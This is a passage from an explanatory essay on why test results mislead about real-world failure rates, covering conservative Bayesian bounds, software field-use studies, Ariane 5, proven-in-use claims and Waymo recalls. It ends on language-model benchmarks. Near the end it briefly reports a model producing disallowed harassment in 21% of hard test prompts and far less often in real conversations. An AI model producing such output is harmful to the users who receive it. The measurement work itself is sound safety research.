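All three rows use the same driving record. The 69 million miles are data, and they raise the company's confidence about City A from 90% to 95%. The initial 90% is an assumption, as is everything used to apply the result to City B. Lowering one judgement from 99% to 80% adds over 150 million miles to the driving required.

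Even if the company is 80% confident that City B is no worse than City A, City B needs more driving than City A did. This is partly because the company's 90% belief applies only to City A. The worst-case prior also puts the whole 20% doubt on a single possibility, that the car is almost perfectly safe in City A but just misses the target in City B. No amount of driving in City A can count against this possibility, because it predicts a clean record there.

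A car that drives perfectly in City A may still fail in City B because of events that never occur in City A. If only City B has trams, for example, the car may not be able to handle one. The company has to include the chance of such events in ε, its doubt about City B. Conservative Bayesian inference doesn't estimate ε, so someone has to work it out beforehand.

*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) examines what might justify believing that the new environment is no worse. One example is a stress test, in which testers deliberately increase the frequency of the kinds of demand on which the system fails most often and leave everything within each kind unchanged. The overall failure rate must then be at least as high in testing as in use, whatever the failure rate on each kind. Even an argument this strong fails if a novel event occurs in use. A kind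 of demand that makes up 0% of the tests and 1% of use is more common in use, and the system may fail on it every time.

They also found that too much good evidence from the old environment can weaken the claim for the new one. In a similar example, the company is 90% confident in each city that the car meets its design goal, and 95% confident that City B is no worse. The target is one death in 100 million miles. Assessing City B on its own takes 75.5 million fatality-free miles. Their formula gives these requirements when the company also uses its record from City A:

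| Fatality-free miles in City A | Miles needed in City B |
|---|---|
| 75.5 million | 51 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

An extremely long clean record is more likely if the car is almost perfect in City A than if it merely meets its goal there. The record therefore makes it more plausible that the car is almost perfect in City A and just inadequate in City B, relative to its merely meeting its goal in both. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that nobody believes in such a combination, and they agree that experience wouldn't usually support it. But nothing the company has stated rules it out. If the company has evidence against it, that evidence should be added to the calculation as a further constraint.

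It is also easy to misidentify the worst prior. For example, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues reported a rise in confidence from 84.4% to 89.9% for 1,000 winter scenarios. For the same beliefs and evidence, the formulas of Salako and colleagues give a rise from 82.7% to 84.7%. The prior behind the 84.7% meets every constraint stated in the winter example, so 89.9% can't be the lowest confidence. Reusing old evidence still raises confidence, but by about two percentage points rather than five and a half.

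An estimate that is conservative for one purpose isn't necessarily conservative for another. Bishop and colleagues warn against simply multiplying out their worst-case failure probability to predict how a system will survive its next thousand demands, because a different prior is the worst one for that prediction. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied records that show when a vehicle's safety monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. They found that trying to use such records conservatively can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. Their model assumes a stable operational profile, so a change of environment would be an additional problem.

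### When a small estimate is incomplete and when it is meaningless

A small missing-mass estimate is incomplete, but still useful, if the testers can defend two further numbers. One is M, the largest frequency ratio among the types that testing could produce. The other is an upper limit on ε. Together they give

Q(U) ≤ M × P(U) + ε.

With P(U) = 10⁻⁴, M = 10 and ε no higher than 0.1%, the unseen mass in use is at most 0.2%. Half of this is the test result multiplied by the assumed M, and the rest is the assumed limit on ε. If ten times as much testing lowers P(U) to 10⁻⁵, the total falls to 0.11%. No amount of testing can take it below 0.1%, so further improvement has to come from learning about real use. For example, a random sample of 3,000 real demands with no novel events among them would support the 0.1% limit on ε at 95% confidence.

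Sometimes the testers can defend a value of M but not a limit on ε. They can then make a claim about use within the conditions the tests could produce, and they need a way to keep the system within those conditions or to notice when it leaves them.

If they can't defend either number, the estimate is meaningless for deployment. Given their evidence, the unseen mass could still be as high as 100%, just as it could before the first test.

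## Measured gaps in conventional software

Developers seldom compare their tests with what users later do, partly because recording real use can slow a program down and expose private data. Wang, Brun and Orso (2017) made this comparison in *Behavioral Execution Comparison* and knew of no earlier study that had measured the difference systematically.

They chose four Java systems whose own tests ran between 77% and 93% of the code. One was JetUML, an editor for the diagrams programmers use to plan software. The others were Commons IO, Commons Lang and Log4j, widely used libraries of code that other programs call. For JetUML, they recorded 83 people drawing diagrams for an online master's course whose students are mostly professional developers. For each library, they ran the tests of five open-source programs that use it.

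### What the tests missed

Wang and colleagues used four measures to compare tests with field use. The two simplest count the statements (single instructions) and methods (named blocks of code that each do one job) that ran in the field but never in the tests. The third uses mutants, copies of the program that each contain one small deliberate fault. A run "kills" a mutant if the fault makes the run fail, and the measure is the share of mutants killed in the field that survived the tests.

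The most detailed measure is based on the order in which methods run. The researchers listed every pattern of up to three consecutive steps, which they called temporal invariants. Suppose the tests for a file library always close a file straight after checking its encoding, while another program gets the file's length at that point. The program's sequence is a new pattern, even if the tests have run every method involved.

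The table gives the share of what happened in the field that never happened in the tests.

| System | Statements | Methods | Mutants | Call patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JetUML | 13.0% | 15.4% | not measured | 80.5% |
| Commons IO | 0.5% | 2.2% | 18.2% | 35.4% |
| Commons Lang | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 24.3% |
| Log4j | 10.8% | 12.2% | 6.5% | 70.4% |
| Average | 6.2% | 7.7% | 8.6% | 52.6% |

If the tests missed a method, they also missed every pattern that contains it, so the last column includes everything in the methods column. It also includes new combinations of familiar methods. JetUML has 603 methods, which could in principle form about 364,000 ordered pairs and 219 million ordered triples. A modest set of tests can run nearly every method, but not in every order. The Commons Lang tests ran 99.7% of the statements that the client programs used but missed about a quarter of the patterns.

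In JetUML, most of the new patterns arose because users did things in an order the developers hadn't expected. Every test that copied part of a diagram pasted it immediately, whereas some users copied, then cut, then pasted. Such differences were usually harmless, but JetUML crashed when some users opened it and chose Undo before doing anything else. The developers accepted this as a defect and fixed it. A coverage report would not have revealed the defect, because the tests had run the same code in other circumstances.

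### From missed patterns to missing mass

The 52.6% figure is a share of patterns, not the missing mass in deployment. A pattern that one person produced once counts as much as one that all 83 produced every few seconds. Suppose users produce 100 patterns and the tests cover only 20 of them, but those 20 make up 99.9% of occurrences. The tests have missed 80% of the patterns but only 0.1% of the probability.

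Even that 0.1% may be large or small, depending on what counts as a demand. If a session consists of 1,000 steps, each with an independent 0.1% chance of producing an untested pattern, 63% of sessions contain at least one. A developer would therefore report a missing mass of 0.1% if each step counts as a demand, but 63% if each session does.

The percentage also depends on how much use the researchers observe. Common patterns appear early and rare ones continue to appear later, so the share of patterns missing from the tests would probably have been higher with 8,300 users instead of 83.

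The library figures have another weakness, because the "field" runs were themselves tests. Wang and colleagues argue that the client programs' developers wrote these tests without help from the library's developers, and that the tests call the library in the ways the clients need. That argument is reasonable, but if test suites generally miss much of what people do, the clients' suites will miss some of it too. Only the JetUML row compares tests with people using a program, and those people were all doing similar coursework.

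### Why generated tests barely helped

The researchers then tried to close the gap with EvoSuite, a tool that writes tests automatically by searching for inputs that run as much of the code as possible. They generated five extra sets of tests for each system except Log4j, which wasn't compatible, and each set took 7 to 12 hours.

The extra tests raised the share of all JetUML statements covered from 79.9% to 87.2%, but the share of field patterns missed fell only from 80.5% to 76.7%. For Commons IO and Commons Lang together, the share of field patterns missed fell from 29.9% to 27.7%, and the share of mutants missed stayed at 9.7%.

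EvoSuite targeted code that no test had run, but most of the gap lay in code that the tests had already run in a different order. Much of what it added was trivial. Many tests passed an empty value to a method to trigger its error handling. EvoSuite also checked values after setting them whenever possible, which created patterns such as marking a diagram as modified and then checking whether it was modified. These additions increased the number of tested patterns without making the tests much more like real use.

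Wang (2019), in *Improving In-House Testing Using Field Execution Data*, did better by starting from what users had done. A tool called Replica used the recorded method calls of 747 users of a C program to find behaviour that the existing tests had missed, then generated new inputs to reproduce it. The resulting tests reproduced 73.7% of that behaviour and killed 79.4% of the mutants that the users' runs had killed but the original tests had not. This suggests that automatic generation can make tests more representative if it can use field data, which developers don't have before the first release.

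### What bug reports add

Another way to study the gap is to start with failures users met and ask why testers missed them. Gazzola, Mariani and colleagues (2017), in *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures*, reviewed 567 bug reports for the office suite OpenOffice, the web content system Nuxeo and three add-ons for Eclipse, a programming environment. They studied 119 in detail. They blamed weak testing for 36 of the faults and judged the other 83, or 70%, very hard or impossible to find before release.

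| Why testers missed the fault | Example | Share of the 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Too many combinations to test | Text in brackets disappears when a user changes a paragraph in the Verdana font to bold italics | roughly half to three-fifths |
| Undocumented condition in the application | An add-on can't retrieve a folder whose name ends in a blank | 10–20%, together with the next row |
| Undocumented condition in the environment | An add-on fails under heavy load because one version of the Java runtime reorders its operations | included above |
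| Conditions that testers could not reproduce | An add-on ignores code that uses a feature of Java released later | 2 faults, or 1.7% |
| Weak testing | An add-on reports a conflict between two files with identical changes | 36 faults, or 30% |

Gazzola and colleagues give the range for undocumented conditions, and the share for combinations is what remains. It was highest in OpenOffice, at 73%.

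Only the two irreproducible faults were impossible for any tester to trigger, because they involved software that didn't exist yet. Gazzola (2017), in *Field Testing of Software Applications*, expected this share to be higher in distributed systems with many users. But more of the 119 could have been novel events for the tests the developers actually ran. For example, those tests may have had no way of producing a folder name that ends in a blank, even though anyone can type one.

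The failures usually took only a few steps to trigger. Of the 70 for which the researchers could count the steps, 54 took no more than three once the program was in the right state. Reaching that state was the difficult part, and 78% of the 83 hard faults depended on something in the user's environment, such as a particular file or operating system.

The 70% figure doesn't mean that the tests were unlike real use, because testing had already removed many of the easy faults. Suppose a program starts with 1,000 easy faults and 100 hard ones, and the testers find 970 of the easy ones and 30 of the hard ones. Of the 100 faults left at release, 70% are hard, compared with about 9% of the original total. A better test team that found all the easy faults would raise the figure to 100%.

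Somebody also has to notice and report a failure before it can be studied. In 44 of the 83 cases, the program gave a wrong result without any sign of an error, so similar failures probably went unreported. The researchers also left out reports that contained only a memory dump and a list of the calls that led to the crash. They counted each fault once, however many people ran into it, although in Adams's IBM data some faults caused failures a thousand times as often as others. So 70% is a share of the reported faults they could study, and may be quite different from the share of failures users experienced.

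The classification also depends on judgement. Two researchers sorted the faults independently and the whole group settled disagreements, but a stricter judge might say that testers should try inputs such as a trailing blank. If all the faults with undocumented causes moved to the "weak testing" row, the 70% would fall to between 50% and 60%. Gazzola and colleagues think the true figure is higher than 70%, because a vague bug report can make a complicated fault look simple.

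*What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?* (Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, compared 7,128 defects found after release with the same number that developers caught beforehand. The clearest difference was the age of the code. In C and C++ projects, a randomly chosen defect found after release was in older code than a randomly chosen defect caught before release about 81% of the time. Part of this difference may follow from the definitions, since users can't report a fault in code until it has been around long enough to reach them. The study measured properties of the code and its history but had no record of what people did with the software, so it provides less evidence about use.

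None of these studies can show how wrong a missing-mass estimate was. To find out, testers would have to draw their tests at random, sort them into types and state an estimate before release. Then they would have to sort a random sample of real demands the same way and count how many belonged to types the tests had missed. Wang and colleagues came closest, because they looked for the same patterns in tests and in use. But JetUML's developers had chosen their tests by hand, so a count of the patterns seen once in those tests wouldn't give a valid Good–Turing estimate. The recordings are public, however, and someone could use them to find how many of the 83 users produced an untested pattern, and how often.

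### Ariane 5

Even use by real customers tests software only under the conditions those customers had. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that had never failed in this way on Ariane 4.

The software ran in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. Part of it aligned the system before launch and had no use after lift-off. On Ariane 4, engineers let this part run for about 40 seconds into the flight so they could restart the countdown quickly if it stopped at the last moment. They had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and didn't need the feature, but the designers kept it so the two rockets would have the same software.

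During those 40 seconds, the software calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, a format that can't hold anything above 32,767. On Ariane 5, the number exceeded that limit. The software treated this as an equipment fault and shut its computer down. The back-up unit ran identical software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer then processed the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't occurred. The rocket turned so sharply that it began to break apart, which triggered its self-destruct system.

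Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause an error of this kind. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload. They believed that physical limits or a wide safety margin would keep those three small enough. Ariane 4's path in the first 40 seconds could not make the horizontal variable too large, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

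Of the assumptions behind a failure bound, only the assumption that later demands match earlier ones broke down. The software was practically unchanged, and nobody could have overlooked a failure of this kind on Ariane 4. But the excessive value was a novel event: it had zero probability on an Ariane 4 flight and was almost certain on Ariane 5's normal path. A hundred clean Ariane 4 flights would have supported a claim, at 99% confidence, that the system fails on at most 4.5% of flights, yet it would have failed on nearly all Ariane 5 flights.

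The back-up unit was designed with random hardware failures in mind, which rarely affect two units at once. It offered no protection because two copies of the same program usually fail together when given the same input.

Testers often have to guess what users will do, but engineers plan a rocket's path in advance, so these testers had a good forecast. The project partners agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the unit's tests didn't include it. Simulations of the whole flight did follow the new trajectory, but they used a software model in place of the real unit, partly because the engineers considered the unit fully qualified already. The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated signals from the predicted flight would have exposed the fault, and simulations after the accident reproduced it. The European Space Agency's press release *Ariane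 501* (1996) lists simulating real trajectories on the unit's electronics among the corrective measures.

### Claims that equipment is "proven in use"

Engineers have good reasons to reuse equipment with a long record, and some safety rules let them count that record as evidence. The best known is IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic systems that keep machinery and industrial plant safe. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) covers instruments that a company knows well but nobody has assessed under the standard. The company may use such an instrument in a safety system only if it can show that the instrument is proven in use.

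In *Proven in use*, the certification consultancy exida describes the evidence a company needs: enough operating hours, a revision history, a fault-reporting system and field failure data. These records help show how long the equipment ran, whether it stayed the same and whether anyone would have noticed a failure, but they don't show that the next installation will make the same demands on it.

The standard separately requires the earlier conditions of use to be the same as the new ones or sufficiently close to them, as the controls manufacturer Omron explains in *Can an E/E/PE safety-related system contain hardware and/or software that was not…* (E/E/PE stands for electrical, electronic or programmable electronic). If the conditions differ in any way, the company must supply analysis and tests as well as the record of earlier use. For existing software, the supplement *Functional safety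 of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2016) covers claims based on earlier use only at the lower two of the standard's four safety levels.

Most of the argument is about what "sufficiently close" means. Graydon (2013), in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a contribution to a mailing list on system safety, described the claim as an argument by analogy: a product worked in one situation, another situation is like the first, so the product will work there too. Operating hours strengthen only the first step, that the product worked in the original situation. Another participant in the discussion imagined a program with a fatal flaw that its present surroundings never trigger. Running it there for a thousand years without a failure would not make it any safer elsewhere.

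RVS, a German computer-safety group, published an example of how convincing the analogy can seem. A control program has run for half a million hours without an error. Its owner wants to move it to equipment with new peripheral chips, and has persuaded the assessor that the new chips and their drivers behave exactly like the old ones, with at most one failure in 100 million hours. RVS objected that the software part of the standard, as it stood in 2013, would have allowed the move without that evidence, because it required only "sufficiently similar" specified use. Even on the original equipment, half a million hours without an error support only a claim of at most one failure in about 109,000 hours, at 99% confidence.

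*Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW* (Loebl, 2013) describes such a claim, which Loebl reviewed for the US nuclear regulator between 2008 and 2010. A company argued that its software was suitable for new power reactors because it had run for four or five decades without a failure. For software that acts only in an emergency, the number and kind of emergencies matter much more than the years, so fifty years without a failure would count as ten passed tests if there had been ten emergencies.

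An engineer who calls two settings sufficiently close is in effect putting limits on M, the largest frequency ratio, and ε, the share of novel events. The Ariane 5 inquiry recommended a practical check for novel events, in which engineers list every assumption in the code about its input values and compare each with the restrictions on how the equipment may be used. That comparison would have exposed the horizontal velocity problem if it had included the new trajectory.

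The same check would have missed the crash in JetUML, because comparing the commands one by one would have revealed nothing new. Undo was an ordinary menu command, and the tests had already run its code. The only difference in real use was that someone chose Undo first.

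## Robotaxis and conditions that arrive together

A fleet of cars can fail much as JetUML did, when each car meets a situation it can handle but too many meet it at once. This happened to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco.

### The San Francisco blackout

The power cut affected nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker first. According to Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service, had its cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

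Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, describes images of robotaxis that had apparently stopped in intersections and traffic lanes, some blocking others. Staff may have to move one car before they can free the next, which is difficult if their system treats every car as independent. Smith initially speculated that the cause was lost wireless connections or a poorly managed queue of requests. Waymo's later description of a backlog fits the second explanation.

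Waymo had designed its cars to handle dark traffic signals, and it reports that having them ask for confirmation had worked in smaller outages. It had introduced this procedure early in its deployment and had not yet adapted it to the size of its current fleet. Waymo doesn't say how many requests the cars made or how many cars got stuck, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from the 7,000 crossings.

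### The same requests, scattered or all at once

An example with invented numbers shows how much the timing matters. Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis, and each has a 1% chance of needing confirmation in any minute. Together they make about 10 requests a minute, or 600 an hour. Ten remote workers who take 30 seconds on average to answer a request can handle 20 a minute, twice as many as they usually get.

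If requests arrive at random, the standard formula for this kind of queue gives each one about a 4% chance of having to wait. But if a blackout makes 600 cars send requests at the same moment, and the workers answer ten every 30 seconds, the last ten cars wait almost half an hour.

| | Spread over an hour | All at once |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 600 | 600 |
| Average wait | 0.2 seconds | 14 minutes 45 seconds |
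| Longest wait | typically about 20 seconds | 29 minutes 30 seconds |
| Waits of more than two minutes | practically none | 550 |

A real blackout could be worse, because a car that waits in a traffic lane may block others, which then need help too.

Suppose a wait of more than two minutes counts as a failure, and one such blackout happens each year. The service then fails on 550 of about 5.3 million requests a year, or roughly 1 in 9,600. This rate meets a target of 1 in 1,000, but all the failures happen within half an hour in the same city.

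Testers who sample requests independently won't find this problem. They might draw 4,603 requests at random from a year's log, send each to a remote worker and get a prompt answer every time. The sample has about a 41% chance of including a request from the blackout, but the worker will answer that one promptly too, because the other 599 cars aren't waiting. Drawing more requests doesn't help, because the test profile can contain every kind of request in exactly the right proportion and still never produce a queue.

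A power cut makes 100 or more requests for help in the same minute likely because it affects all the cars together. Someone who assumed that each car's need for help was independent of the others' would also badly underestimate this risk, putting the chance at less than 1 in 10⁶⁰.

One remedy is to treat each hour of the whole service as a single demand and each bad hour as one failure. But a year has only 8,760 such demands. Even if none fails, the zero-failure bound at 99% confidence still allows four or five bad hours a year, and the bound assumes that the hours are independent.

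It would be quicker to simulate a blackout and send the remote workers 600 requests at once. Someone would have to think of blackouts to run this test, but people had already thought of similar emergencies. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had called for emergency planning that allowed for overwhelmed remote workers. In late 2024, an advisory committee to the US Department of Transportation had also recommended planning for emergencies.

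Waymo's main technical change is to send its cars information about power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. In the example, if only 60 cars requested help instead of 600, the longest wait would fall to two and a half minutes. But the cars would then make more decisions without a human check, so Waymo needs evidence that they make those decisions well. The 7,000 crossings provide some evidence, though Waymo doesn't say how many of them followed a confirmation.

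### How doubt about independence changes a clean record

An assessor may think that tests are probably independent without being sure. Salako and Zhao worked out how much confidence a clean record supports in that case. In their model, successive results can be positively dependent, meaning that each tends to match the one before, so a failure can make the next more likely and successes can come in long runs. The assessor states a prior for the failure rate and a probability that this dependence exists. Conservative Bayesian inference then gives the lowest confidence consistent with both.

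In the worst case, all the doubt is assigned to the possibility that the system misses its target and gives the same result every time. If such a system fails on 1 demand in 1,000 overall, it has a 99.9% chance of passing every test, however many are run.

The table applies their formula to one of the paper's priors. The target is at most 1 failure in 10,000 demands, and before testing the assessor is 63% confident that the system meets it. The last column gives the lowest possible confidence if the assessor thinks there is a 5% chance of positive dependence.

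| Tests without a failure | Confidence if the tests are certainly independent | Lowest confidence with 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 79% |
| 22,000 | 96% | 83% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 100% | 17% |

Confidence rises at first because the clean record rules out bad systems with independent failures. It then falls because the record becomes too clean to be likely if failures are independent. Even a system that fails only once in 20,000 demands, twice as good as the target, would almost certainly fail at least once in a million independent tests, while a system whose results always match would probably pass them all. Salako and Zhao suggest ordinary reasons for such a record, such as tests that are easier than real use or a checker that misses failures.

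Few assessors would believe that every result must match the first, so the 17% is a worst case rather than a realistic forecast. Allowing for the opposite possibility, that failures and successes tend to alternate, made no noticeable difference to the estimate from a record with no failures.

A robotaxi fleet can make far more trips than independent tests. If 1,000 cars with the same software pass the same roadworks on the same day, they provide much less evidence about roadworks in general than if they had passed 1,000 different sites. The method can't estimate the risk of a blackout. Salako and Zhao acknowledge that their model doesn't represent failures that cluster at particular times or places.

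### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's freeway incidents also came in clusters, with 13 of them on three days. Companies report safety defects to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and a robotaxi "recall" is usually a software update. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of a recall it decided on in June. In Phoenix, one car drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks on 11 April, and five did so on 19 April. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes on 18 May.

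Waymo said this happened because the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Waymo restricted freeway driving, began updating the cars on 16 June and started to return to freeways on 25 June.

The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, followed by three on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) explains that the department cited repeated entries into active construction zones. In another incident, on Highway 280, a robotaxi tried to pass police cars that were slowing the traffic.

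Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. It had been driving on them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). On 19 November, it filed a new recall over closed lanes. It was still working on a remedy when Claims Journal published *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

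Roadworks were already familiar, and the cars were built to handle them. Freeway service probably made freeway closures a larger share of what the cars encountered, so the frequency ratio for closures may have risen. But the causes Waymo gave for the June recall are faults in how the software handled a known condition. A better estimate of how often closures occur would have helped Waymo judge how much the faults mattered, but it wouldn't have fixed them.

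The incident counts don't show that the June update helped, though it may have. Waymo listed 13 events over 38 days in spring, and Rivers reports 11 over 40 days in autumn. Waymo's list may be incomplete, since it refers to "other events", and the fleet was probably larger by autumn. Comparing the two periods properly would require knowing how many closures the cars encountered in each.

A recall's vehicle count can't replace that figure, because it is only the number of cars that had the software. The counts also cover different groups of cars.

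| Action | Vehicles | Cars covered |
|---|---|---|
| School bus recall, December 2025 | 3,067 | driverless cars with certain fifth-generation software |
| Freeway construction recall, June 2026 | 3,871 | fifth-generation cars able to use freeways without a driver |
| School bus query, November 2026 | 2,895 | cars that Waymo operates |
| Two recalls, November 2026 | 4,488 | apparently the whole fleet, fifth and sixth generations |

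The Machine Record, an online register of incidents, mentions a report that put the November recalls at 3,871 vehicles. That is the same as the June figure, so the reporter may have copied it from the earlier recall. Rivers, who refers to the new recall documents, gives 4,488 for November.

### School buses, floods and police officers

In autumn 2025, a software change caused failures in a condition that had stayed the same. Waymo's cars have long had a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then drove on while its lights were still flashing, because the software classified them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives this explanation and records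 12 citations. None of the incidents caused a collision.

When NHTSA opened its first investigation in October 2025, it noted that Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles that July. None of those miles tested the August software. The assumption that the system stays the same had failed, so even a perfect operational profile for school buses wouldn't have made the old record valid for the new release.

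Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November 2025, but incidents continued. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one in Austin on 12 January. The robotaxi stopped correctly, then prompted a remote worker to say whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The situation was familiar, but the worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

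In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The update may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the period after it may have been longer. Suppose there were ten incidents a month for the two months before the update, and four a month for the nine school months after it. Nearly two-thirds of the incidents would have come after the update, even though it had cut the rate by 60%.

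NHTSA keeps the total confidential, so the public can't tell whether something like this happened. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points this out and adds that a query is not a finding. It also quotes Waymo as saying the company has received no citations since March.

A flood-related fault led to another recall in May 2026. On faster roads, a car that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane might slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The car detected the flooding but responded badly, so this too was a known condition. More floods in new cities would make the fault more serious but wouldn't explain it.

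The second recall of 19 November concerned police officers and others who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a robotaxi obeyed an officer's directions and something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had completed the update by 6 November. Hand signals were familiar, but the tests may have poorly covered hand signals combined with an interruption. Without knowing what Waymo tested, it's impossible to say whether this was a mismatch between testing and real use or just a mistake.

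These conditions can also occur together. During the San Francisco blackout, police had to direct traffic at some junctions, so the same power cut caused both dark traffic lights and hand signals. A simulator that sampled the two independently would seldom put them on the same street, let alone on hundreds of streets on the same afternoon.

### What the crash record shows

Waymo's strongest evidence is its crash record. The company says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure that Rivers repeats. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reported that in December 2025 the company also claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. These are the company's own figures, but the claimed differences are large. Suppose human drivers would have had 40 serious crashes over the same miles and the robotaxis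 had two. The reduction would then be at least 82%, at 95% confidence.

The comparison is fair only if the human drivers faced similar conditions. Crashes are more common per mile in some places than in others, and at some times of day. To adjust for this, an analyst divides human driving by area, road type and hour, and finds the crash rate for each group. The benchmark is the average of these rates, weighted by the share of robotaxi miles in each group:

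benchmark = (robotaxi share of group 1 × human rate in group 1) + (robotaxi share of group 2 × human rate in group 2) + …

Suppose human drivers have five injury crashes per million miles downtown and 1.5 elsewhere, and drive 20% of their miles downtown. Their average is 2.2. If robotaxis drive 70% of their miles downtown, the human benchmark adjusted for location is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 3.95. A robotaxi fleet with one injury crash per million miles would have 55% fewer crashes per mile than the human average and 75% fewer than the adjusted benchmark. If the robotaxis drove less than 20% of their miles downtown, the adjustment would lower the benchmark and make their record look less impressive.

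Testers use the same reweighting when the proportions of demands change, and it has the same weakness here. If the analyst divides the miles by area and hour but not by weather, the benchmark may be wrong for cars that stay off the road in storms. The crashes must also be comparable. People often don't report minor collisions to the police, so a company that records every scrape can look worse than it is unless the analyst corrects for this or counts only serious crashes.

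A well-adjusted crash record is good evidence that the cars have been safer than human drivers on the roads and at the times they drove. It also gives some reason to expect a good record in a similar city. The incidents in closed lanes and near school buses don't contradict that record, since Waymo reported no collisions from either, and a car that blocks a street in a blackout may not hit anything. But because these mistakes can happen without a crash, the crash record is a poor measure of how often the cars make them.

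A fleet can also have a low average crash rate but be dangerous on one type of road. Suppose a fleet has 95% fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers on 98% of its miles, but twice as many per mile on a new road type that makes up the other 2%. If human drivers have the same serious crash rate on the new road type as elsewhere, the fleet still has 91% fewer serious crashes overall. If it drove half its miles on the new road type, it would have slightly more serious crashes than human drivers.

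Collecting evidence about the new road type alone takes time. If people have one serious crash there every five million miles, a robotaxi fleet would have to drive about 15 million miles there without a serious crash to show, at 95% confidence, that it is no worse. In October 2025, NHTSA said Waymo was driving about two million miles a week. If 5% of those miles were on the new road type, the fleet would need almost three years to reach 15 million miles there.

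Experience in other cities can shorten this if the company can justify the comparison, as in the calculations for City A and City B. Waymo also runs closed-course trials and phased tests on public roads before it opens in a new city, according to Paoletto. These tests can find trams or unfamiliar signs that the old record didn't include. A small trial fleet is less likely to find problems that appear only when hundreds of cars need help at once.

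## Predicting how language models fail in use

Developers usually test language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark score can differ greatly from the failure rate in real use. GPT-5.4 Thinking produced disallowed harassment 21% of the time on the difficult prompts reported in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a new model and its predecessors. In real ChatGPT conversations, it did so in only 63.4 of every 100,000 replies, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The test rate was about 330 times the rate in real conversations.

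Both figures can be right, because OpenAI built the prompts around cases its existing models handled badly. Such prompts help developers find faults, but users can learn almost nothing from the 21% about how often to expect the problem.

### What a score leaves out

In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) argues that two people can use the same model and face different risks of failure. A benchmark score describes how a model did on chosen tasks under a chosen scoring rule, while reliability is the probability that the model will do what a particular user needs, without failing, in future use. To estimate reliability from a benchmark score, an assessor has to specify who will use the model, for what, and what counts as a failure.

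Differences in what counts as a failure can change the result even when the model's answers stay the same. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, declines to answer 15 and gets 5 wrong. A hospital that passes declined questions to a pharmacist may count only the 5 wrong answers as failures. For a student with nobody else to ask, the 15 declined questions are failures too, which brings the total to 20.

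A model's accuracy can also depend on how a prompt is formatted. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. A benchmark that uses a single format can't reveal such differences. The experiment doesn't measure the failure rate in real use, because that rate depends on how often people use each format.

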